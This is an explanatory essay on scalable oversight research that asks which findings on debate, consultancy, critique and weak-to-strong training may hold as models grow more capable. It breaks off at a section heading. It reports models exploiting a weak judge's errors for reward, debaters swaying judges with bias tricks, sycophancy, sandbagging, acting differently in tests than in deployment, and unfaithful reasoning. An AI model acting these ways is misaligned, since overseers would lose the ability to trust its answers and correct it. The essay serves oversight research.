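# Which oversight findings on current AI models are likely to survive a jump in capability

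## What oversight experiments measure and what a capability jump changes

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that develops methods for a weaker supervisor to judge or train an AI model whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. The supervisor, usually called the judge, can be a person or a smaller model. Researchers test four main methods. In debate, two models argue against each other before the judge. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer. In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels.

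Oversight experiments use today's models to test methods intended for much stronger ones. A capability jump is a rise in the supervised model's ability well beyond the range tested in an experiment. A finding survives the jump if its effect keeps the same direction and stays large enough to use.

### Why an answer nobody can check is a problem

Developers shape today's AI assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Their ratings would reward code that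 looks right, even if it is flawed.

The difficulty remains when a model replaces the human rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only a weaker judge model's approval as the reward. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors. This judge hacking makes training a harsher test of the judge than a one-off evaluation, because the model has thousands of training steps in which to find the judge's mistakes.

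*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in deployment the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Some random error in a training reward is tolerable as long as the reward favours right answers on average, but averaging doesn't help a person who accepts one wrong answer about a contract or a drug dose. An oversight method that is good enough for training can therefore be too weak for deployment.

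### How experimenters imitate a stronger model

An oversight experiment needs questions whose correct answers (the ground truth) the experimenter knows but the judge would find hard to work out. Experimenters arrange this by using a judge that has less information, ability or expertise than the model.

The simplest handicap is to withhold information from the judge, who must answer questions about a story or article that only the models can read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used this arrangement and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in which the judge was simply a weaker model. The difference matters for any forecast because a judge who lacks a text could check every claim if given it, but a judge who cannot follow a proof gains little from seeing all of it.

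The supervisor in an oversight experiment can be slightly or far less capable than the model it oversees. In their 2026 mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Burns and colleagues tested a much larger gap, using supervisors of roughly GPT-2's level to label data for GPT-4.

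The usual design for the expertise handicap is sandwiching, which *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) turned into a research procedure. The model is more capable than the non-experts in the experiment but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by prompting or training it, without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts score the outcome at the end. In an example Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people without clinical training, who may not consult a clinician or the medical literature, try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice.

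*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to people who direct a coding model in everyday language but cannot verify the software it writes. It measures success by how close these users' supervision comes to that of experts.

Sandwiching has the advantage of testing real people on realistic work. But it needs experts who can recognise a good result, and if a model outperforms every expert, nobody can score its work. A commenter on Cotra's post expected the main failure to be work that looks good to its supervisors but isn't.

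### One round of each method

Take a mathematics problem whose correct answer is 12, with 15 as a tempting wrong answer.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, such as 12 and 15. Each can attack the other's reasoning, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that an opponent would expose flaws the judge could not find alone. Researchers also run debates without assigned sides. In the version that Kenton and colleagues used for training, one player, the solver, writes a solution and the other, the critic, argues that it is wrong. The judge then votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, so one player gains only what the other loses. A longer version lets the solver rebut the critic before the vote.

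In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. In the assigned form, the experimenter picks the answer at random, so the consultant defends 15 about half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it has chosen itself. If a judge always trusts the consultant, the judge's accuracy is 50% in the assigned form, however able the model is, but in the open form it matches the model's own accuracy. When the model improves from 70% to 95%, so does that judge. Accuracy under open consultancy can therefore rise from one generation of models to the next with no improvement in oversight.

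In critique, a model lists what is wrong with a proposed answer before a judge rates it. For example, the judge might read a solution ending in 15 together with a note that the third line drops a minus sign. Critique can overlap with debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the word debate for a set-up in which the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's stance or argument. The critic is closer to a verifier than to an advocate. The paper compares this set-up with consultancy and with showing the judge the answer alone. Each model's reward also matters, since a critic rewarded for every rejection has a different incentive from one rewarded for being right.

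Weak-to-strong training involves no argument. Burns and colleagues carry it out in three steps:

1. They train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. Some of those labels are wrong.
2. They train a strong model on the small model's labels.
3. They train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling for comparison.

Burns and colleagues hoped that the strong model would use what it already knows about the task to do better than the small model's labels, an outcome they call weak-to-strong generalization. If it only imitated its supervisor, it would learn to answer 15 wherever the small model did.

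### What the scores mean

Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, means little without a baseline. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debate group and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancy group. The ten-point gap between the final scores therefore comes mostly from the gain with debate and only slightly from the decline with consultancy.

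The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and it can be high even when the judge's accuracy is high. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the judge approves every answer. The judge's accuracy is 80% and its false approval rate is 100%. If a stronger model gets 95 right, the same judge, still approving everything, reaches 95% accuracy, but its false approval rate is still 100%. A result reported only as accuracy is therefore hard to extrapolate to more capable models. In their training study, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between verdict and truth that counts both wrong approvals and wrong rejections and gives no credit for approving everything.

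Performance gap recovered (PGR), which comes from the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, expresses a gain as a share of the gain that was possible:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

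PGR depends on both the baseline score and the ceiling score. If the weak model stays at 60%, a new strong model raises the ceiling to 95%, and training on the weak labels now gives 74%, two points more than before, PGR still drops to 0.4. The baseline also varies between papers. The debate-training study uses the strong model trained without a critic rather than the weak judge. On held-out problems, that baseline peaked at 72.6%, debate at 74.7% and training on correct answers at 77.3%, so the reported recovery of about 45% is a gain of roughly two percentage points.

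### Two kinds of jump

A stronger model can be judged by a human or by the previous model generation. A human judge stays the same while models improve, so the capability gap (how much stronger the model is than its judge) widens with every generation. When the previous generation is the judge, both sides improve and the gap may stay about as wide as before. Kenton and colleagues consider this second arrangement a natural way for AI development to proceed, and designed their 2026 experiments to imitate it.

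With a fixed judge, the findings most at risk are those that hold only across a modest capability gap. Some evidence already suggests that oversight gets worse as the gap widens. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites 2025 work on four oversight games, including debate, and in all four the overseer's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Findings about how people weigh arguments are safer because the people stay the same, even though the arguments put to them change.

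Those facts about people offer little guidance when the judge is a previous-generation model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast in its title, and model judges also differ from one another. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the two judges started with nearly the same accuracy, a new judge's test scores are not enough to predict how it will respond to a debate.

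A capability jump can also change which of two methods works better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step to reach a consensus. With the same advisers throughout, the cooperative procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but debate won by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger judges. A developer who upgraded the judge might therefore have to switch methods. The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one pair of advisers, and because only the judge changed, a better judge also meant a smaller capability gap between judge and advisers. In a real succession of models, the advisers would improve too.

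A chain of model judges also risks passing mistakes from one model to the next. Burns and colleagues tested a chain on chess puzzles, with each model labelling data for the next larger one, and it worked better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. But people may directly check only the first link, and a mistake that one model passes on becomes part of the standard for the next. A result from a single step cannot show how such mistakes build up over five steps.

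### How fast the jumps are coming

Estimates from November 2026 suggest that large jumps are a present concern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI developer Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,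 so outsiders can check only part of this.

The second estimate concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham used them to calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

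Some commentators doubt that these numbers reflect a lasting acceleration. In the discussion thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes most of OpenAI's drop to two years of delayed pretraining work that arrived at once. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 comment, suspects that Anthropic's speed-up is the same one-time gain from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI's models showed in 2024. The dispute matters more for predicting progress in 2027 than for assessing an oversight result measured on older models, since their successors have already improved a great deal under either explanation.

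Faster progress also makes the two kinds of jump harder to distinguish. If developers release models at the same intervals while capabilities grow twice as fast, the gap between each generation and the one that judges it roughly doubles, even though the judge is improving too.

Neither estimate gives the size of the capability jump relevant to a particular oversight result. METR's Anthropic figure is based largely on tasks with clear answers, where supervisors need the least help. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Models are also trained to win debates in that later stage, so they could become considerably better at persuading a judge while pretraining loss stayed flat.

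## How to list the assumptions behind a result

A headline such as "debate makes judges more accurate" leaves out the conditions under which researchers measured the gain. Only some of those conditions will change as models become more capable, so a forecast of whether the result will hold starts with a list of them.

In psychology, Simons and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that every empirical paper include a statement identifying and justifying the populations to which its findings should apply. FORRT's glossary entry on the term adds that readers can assume any condition missing from the statement doesn't affect whether the effect will replicate. If an oversight paper has no such statement, the reader has to write one.

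### The procedure

1. State the result as a full claim, naming the judge, the model, the task, the baseline and the capability gap.
2. Ask what would have to change for the effect to vanish.
3. Write down each answer as an assumption, in a sentence that could turn out to be false.
4. Mark each assumption as tested, built in or left open. Researchers test an assumption when they vary the condition and measure what happens. They build it in when their set-up guarantees it. Otherwise they leave it open.

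Asking what would make the effect vanish can uncover an assumption that the original researchers missed. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered more questions correctly than either the people or the assistant did alone. They suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because people had longer conversations about harder questions, but it also fits a simpler strategy, in which people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

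If that explanation is right, the gain would vanish if the people knew nothing that the model didn't, which becomes more likely with each generation of models. Recchia and colleagues ran their own experiment with specialised questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. People with a model's help reached 71% accuracy, below the 75% the model reached alone. Their explanation does not account for the gain Bowman and colleagues also found on reading-comprehension questions.

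For marking the assumptions, a good model is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their argument has four main claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
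- Its error rate will not drift too far during deployment.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

They divide most of these assumptions into smaller claims, then list the evidence for each and the ways it could fail. Where they have only a hunch, they leave the evidence box blank. A forecaster should do the same to show which parts of the forecast are guesses.

### Eight assumptions

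Results on debate, consultancy, critique and weak-to-strong training depend mostly on eight assumptions. Each result usually depends on only some of them, and each assumption has a sign to look for.

1. The judge can check the point on which the verdict turns. In a dispute about a proof, that point might be one line of algebra. A result depends on this if accuracy falls when the judge loses the evidence or tool used for checking. The judge must also actually check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues reviewed the correct verdicts of one judge model. It had verified the answer in 67–82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one, and debate did not improve its verdicts.

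2. The helping model knows something the judge does not. This can be a text, a fact or a skill. The sign is that the help stops working once the judge has the same information or can classify answers equally well. Elasky and colleagues measured this by comparing the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with that of the unaided judge. Debate helped only where the critic was better, although they tested just five pairs of models.

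3. Truth is easier to defend than falsehood. If two debaters are equally skilled, the one with the right answer should win more often. A result depends on this whenever the judge has little to go on except the arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's attachment to what they heard first. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using these tricks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The study kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so the average trick may be weaker. A model trained to persuade might find stronger ones.

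4. The model has not been trained to win over this judge. The sign is that researchers only prompted the models, or trained them on something other than the judge's approval. How much training matters also depends on the judge: in their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate held up much less well after they weakened the judge, though an extra rebuttal made up for part of the loss.

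5. Supervisor and supervised make different mistakes. If they make the same ones, the judge approves exactly the errors it should catch. Look for a judge and a model from the same family, or for a method that relies on several judges voting. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for voting. For K judges with error rate ε and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the panel's error scales as ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K. Three judges with independent errors cut the variance by two thirds, but at a correlation of 0.8 they cut it by only about 13%. Among the paper's five best judges, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by just 0.06 percentage points.

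6. The strong model already represents the right answer. In other words, the model has learned what it needs for the task, even if it does not yet give the right answer when asked. Weak-to-strong training depends on this most directly, because a small model's flawed labels cannot supply much that the strong model lacks. The sign is a gain over the supervisor with no outside source of correct information to explain it.

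7. The model tries as hard, and acts the same, in tests as in use. A result depends on this if researchers infer what a model can or will do from what it did when they tested it. Buhl and colleagues discuss two ways it can fail. A model might avoid trying strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them, or it might behave well in training and differently in deployment. They propose to continue training during deployment, which suits only settings where a few errors do little harm. They had no reliable way to show that a model was not avoiding strategies.

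8. Tasks with known answers stand in for tasks without them. The sign is that researchers scored the judge against an answer key, while the intended use has none. Buhl and colleagues note that a developer can compare human judgments with the truth in mathematics, but that success there may not carry over. In other fields, the developer can check only that judgments look reasonable and avoid known biases.

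### A worked example: debates about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps a judge answer questions about a story that only the debaters can read. The experiments ran between November 2023 and January 2024, mainly with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant.

The questions were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word pieces). Each question had two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model each defended one answer over three rounds, writing their arguments at the same time. They could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Debate was compared with assigned consultancy, where the consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge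 saw about the same amount of text under both methods. In the naive baseline, the judge saw only the question and the two answers.

The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The final test produced 953 human judgments on 47 questions.

| Judge | Naive baseline | Consultancy | Debate | Judge can read the story |
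|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between model judges' naive baseline and their score when they could read the story. Human judges did better than model judges under every method. The human naive score came from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate for human judges is less exact than it looks.

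Khan and colleagues also studied what happens when debaters become more persuasive, by building 20 versions of a debater from four language models. Some versions wrote up to 32 candidate arguments, and a second model, standing in for the judge, picked the most convincing. The researchers ranked the versions in a tournament using Elo ratings, as in chess. Debaters won more easily when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. When copies of the same debater faced each other, judges were more accurate with stronger debaters. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

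Human judges were also less accurate with debaters built on two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. These two produced very similar results although their ratings differed by 139 points, which suggests that people and model judges find different things persuasive.

### Taking the result apart

The full claim is that when GPT-4-Turbo debaters can quote a story the judge cannot read, the judge picks the better-supported of two answers more often after a debate than after assigned consultancy or with no help. The judge has less information than the debaters, but a model judge can be just as capable.

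Assigned consultancy is also a weak baseline, because half the consultants defend a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues, also using random assignment, found in 2024 that debate beat consultancy on every task. Under open consultancy, a judge who trusted a model that had read the story might have scored close to 92.5%, compared with 76% for debate, but that judge would not have been overseeing the model. The comparison between debate and no help is safer than the comparison between debate and consultancy.

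Khan and colleagues gave the helping model extra knowledge by hiding the story from the judge. In their earlier trials without hidden text, GPT-4 debaters did not improve the accuracy of a weaker judge, Claude 2. A capability jump would not remove the advantage of having read the story, but it would add a gap in reasoning ability between the helping model and the judge, which the main experiment did not include.

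The quotation tool let the judge check claims, and the researchers tested how much it mattered. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because the one with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when they could only quote, so free argument helped the wrong side. Model judges also needed firm instructions, because under an early prompt they believed invented quotations as readily as real ones. Even with the tool, human judges reached the wrong verdict in 12% of debates, and in 26% of those cases the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A stronger model may also rely on knowledge that has no source to quote.

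Debaters had an advantage when defending the truth across the 20 debaters tested, which is the study's most encouraging result for a forecast. But developers had already trained these models to be honest. Debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, and the researchers worked to stop this because concessions make the judge look better than it is. A debater that always gave up when wrong would produce 100% accuracy without any real oversight. Some of the truth's advantage may come from debaters arguing less hard for wrong answers, and that part would disappear with a later model that argues equally hard for either answer. Reluctance to lie cannot easily explain, though, why the advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, the same kind of selection helped wrong answers more than right ones, so having an opponent probably matters.

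The study left the effect of training against the judge largely open. Choosing the best of 16 or 32 drafts favours arguments the judge likes, but it does not change the model, and the benefit levelled off for GPT-4-Turbo after 16 drafts. Reinforcement learning can push a model much harder towards arguments the judge likes.

The two-answer format guaranteed two other assumptions. One debater always had the correct answer to defend, so it did not need to work out which answer was right. And even if both debaters and the judge shared a misreading, one debater would still argue for the correct answer. In actual use, a model might propose both answers, and both might be wrong.

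Khan and colleagues also selected questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. This made accuracy easy to score but left disputed questions untested. They did not test whether a model would behave the same way in use, and they doubted whether the method would suit deceptive models.

Their review of human judges' errors gives some idea of what a stronger debater would change. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had used evidence poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations. A more capable model should choose better ones. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence, and better debaters may not prevent many of those errors.

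### Four possible verdicts

Each verdict applies to one claim and one kind of capability jump, so a paper can receive several verdicts. If a claim depends on an assumption that fails, the claim does not survive the jump, even if the other seven assumptions hold.

- Likely to survive: every assumption the claim needs has held across a range of models, or has no link to capability. One example is the finding that more persuasive consultants make judges less accurate when researchers assign the answers at random. A consultant that always succeeded would leave the judge with 50% accuracy, whatever the model.
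- Survives under a named condition: an assumption could fail, but the user can check it or secure it beforehand. Debate about a hidden text should continue to beat no help if verified quotations can settle the question and nobody has trained the debaters to exploit this judge.
- Unlikely to survive: the claim needs something that weakens as models improve, and the method does nothing to restore it. If Recchia and colleagues are right about the factual questions, the advantage of a person and a model over the model alone belongs here.
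- Not yet known: researchers left a necessary assumption open, and other evidence does not settle it. The finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate belongs here for models trained to win debates.

A verdict of "not yet known" should include a description of the missing test. For the persuasion finding, researchers could repeat the tournament with debaters trained to argue equally hard for either answer. If the right answer's advantage still grew with the debaters' ratings, reluctance to lie could not be the cause.

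## How earlier safety findings changed as models grew

Five early safety findings about language models have enough follow-up work to compare the first reports with results from more capable models. In the first reports, larger models were less truthful about common misconceptions, did worse on certain simple tasks, agreed more with users and wrote less faithful reasoning, while their persuasiveness improved only slowly with size. None of the five findings comes from an oversight experiment, but each bears on one of the eight assumptions.

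### Truthfulness about common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. A model trained to predict web text should learn to repeat popular errors, and a larger model should learn them better. The results for GPT-3 fit this prediction. The researchers rated 37.0% of the smallest version's answers as true, but only 20.4% of the largest version's. They rated 94% of a human participant's answers as true.

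Part of the drop in truthfulness came from the scoring. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted, and the smallest model often gave true but useless replies. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 14.2% for the smallest model and 18.2% for the largest. The largest model answered almost every question directly and was usually wrong.

The choice of questions also worked against the largest model. To arrive at 437 of the questions, Lin and colleagues discarded any that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But the effect was still real for the models of 2021. The average truth score also fell with size on the 380 questions they had not filtered, from 0.378 to 0.284, and a separate model family showed the same trend. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary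 trivia.

After developers changed how they trained models, newer ones from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, some trained on human preferences, began to improve with size, though slowly. Lin and colleagues calculated that at this pace a model with 10²⁰ parameters, more than 500 million times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version. They correctly expected faster progress in practice. In January 2025 the TruthfulQA team's update, *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, found that the strongest model it tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored close to the human level on an easier format with two answer choices.

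The update also found that base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, now seemed to improve with size. They still scored well below assistants of similar general ability, so the later training probably accounts for much of the gain.

By then the test had become hard to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team found little sign that models had exploited this, but replaced the format anyway. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that the replacement could also be gamed without the questions, with a score of 68.9% from six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negative words. A model that scores 80% on the new version may know less than the score suggests, and one near the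 human level has little room left to improve.

The episode bears on assumption 6, that the strong model already represents the right answer. Prompting alone gave little support for it. A prompt that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful raised its share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the gain came from evasive answers. Training worked better, which is encouraging for weak-to-strong methods. But the people who supplied the training data could look up the answers, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so the improvement is not evidence that training will bring out right answers that nobody can check.

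### Simple tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, after testing them on models whose training compute spanned about five orders of magnitude. People find most of the winning tasks easy. In Memo Trap, a model must finish a well-known saying with an unusual word. In Redefine, the prompt sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending, or to answer 3.

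McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes: memorised text that outweighs the instructions, imitation of human errors, confusion with an easier task, and misleading examples in the prompt.

A modest increase in scale changed most of these results. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four of the eleven tasks. It fell and then rose again on six, and rose throughout on one.

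Wei and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls and then recovers as models grow when a task contains an easier "distractor" task. One contest question asks what a beagle is not, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". In their explanation, a small model guesses and is right half the time. A medium-sized model connects beagles with dogs but ignores the word "not", so it does worse than chance. A large enough model accounts for the whole question. They had not tested this explanation, but it fits the results on a task about judging bets, where accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4.

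Larger models still did worse on some tasks. GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than any GPT-3 model. Another task hid new instructions in text that models were only supposed to copy. Performance on it first improved with scale, then fell as models got better at following instructions, including the hidden ones.

In the newest retest, Gema, Hägele and colleagues ran nine of the contest tasks on three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). All three scored above 98% on the logic task, where many earlier models' scores had fallen from near 100% to near zero as the models grew. On the two tasks with misleading examples, most scores were almost perfect.

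Gema and colleagues then looked for new tasks on which longer reasoning makes a model less accurate, and found several. In one, models had to count two objects after reading irrelevant statistics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% when it reasoned at length.

More capable models can still do worse on some tasks. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models forecast quantities with accelerating growth that may then collapse. On simulated epidemics, more capable models made worse forecasts because they extended the growth too far (the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62). More capable models did better on series with steady growth and the same kind of collapse (+0.61).

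The results also depended on the scoring rule. In forecasts about a strategy game, capable models did worse when scored on the whole range of values they considered possible, but better when scored only on a yes-or-no question. Similarly, a judge's accuracy can improve while its false approval rate gets worse.

These results bear most directly on assumption 1, that the judge can check the point that decides the verdict. For a debate judge, picking the argument that sounds better is an obvious distractor task. A weak model judge may neither do this well nor check the answer well, a better one may reward good style, and a stronger one may check the answer. If model judges develop this way, their accuracy could fall for a generation or two and then recover. Elasky and colleagues found that one judge checked answers less often when it had a critic's argument to read, which fits the middle stage.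 Nobody has yet measured how judges' accuracy changes across all three stages.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. Perez and colleagues tested it in 2022 by telling models a user's views and then asking a question to which those views implied an answer. Larger models agreed more often. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view on more than 90% of questions about philosophy and about research on language technology. This was true even before developers trained the model on human preferences, so size seemed to be the cause.

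OpenAI's models behaved differently on the language-technology questions. Their agreement with the user rose with a change in training but hardly at all with size. A small and a large base version of GPT-3 both agreed about half the time, as expected by chance. Two later models, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and the other directly on human preferences, agreed 95% and 93% of the time.

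*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) helps to explain how both results could be right. The study measured 13 openly available models from five families at successive stages of training, and found two behaviours with different origins:

- Deference to a claim in the prompt was present in every base model. The base models even ranked sources in the same order as the assistants built from them.
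- Giving way in conversation, where a model drops its stated answer after the user objects, was largely absent from base models and present in every model with later training.

The 2026 study is not fully comparable with the earlier work, because it used wrong answers suggested by a user, while the 2022 test mostly used opinions. It also does not explain why OpenAI's base models scored near chance. But it shows that a single "sycophancy" score combines two things, and that only one of them depends mainly on later training.

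A training change can quickly make a model more sycophantic. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI attributed the flattery to training too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company had not tested for sycophancy, and users in a trial had liked the update.

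The relevant assumption is 4, that the model has not been trained to win over this judge. A result may fail even on a model of the same size if the developer has since trained it on approval. In the 2026 study, when the user's objection named an alternative answer, most models with later training abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. In consultancy, a judge who questions such a model and sees it back down therefore learns little about whether its first answer was wrong.

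### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, added mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the text. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

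Lanham and colleagues tested models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters and found that measured faithfulness rose up to 13 billion, then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) argues that their measure confuses faithfulness with other things. A weak model that favours option A will choose it whatever the reasoning contains, and so look unfaithful. Correcting for such preferences turned the weaker models' high unfaithfulness scores into low ones.

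A strong model's written reasoning can also look unfaithful because the model can reach the answer without it. Suppose a model writes out its working for 7 + 5 but could add the numbers without doing so. Its answer will still be 12 when a researcher deletes the working, which was unnecessary but not misleading. The trend Lanham and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect larger models needing less written help with the same questions.

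Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long reasoning before answering, usually by rewarding correct final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models without this training. But that comparison used a different test from Lanham and colleagues'. The researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions indicating which answer the user preferred, then checked whether a model influenced by the hint mentioned it. A model could pass either test and fail the other.

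The wider evidence conflicts, and the 2023 finding has been neither confirmed nor overturned for current models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers studies in which more accurate models were less faithful, as well as a study that argues larger models are generally more faithful. In one study, faithfulness ranged from under 10% to over 60% depending on the task. The survey attributes the contradictions to differences in methods and models. *Lie to Me* also notes that a model can appear faithful and still omit key factors from its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

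Faithfulness matters for assumption 7, that a model tries as hard and acts the same in tests as in use, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to notice that it is holding back or has recognised a test. A forecaster cannot project either the 2023 decline in faithfulness or the later improvement onto a new model. If an oversight result relies on reading the model's reasoning, the forecaster needs evidence of faithfulness from the new model, on a test that resembles the intended use.

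### From persuasive messages to persuasive conversations

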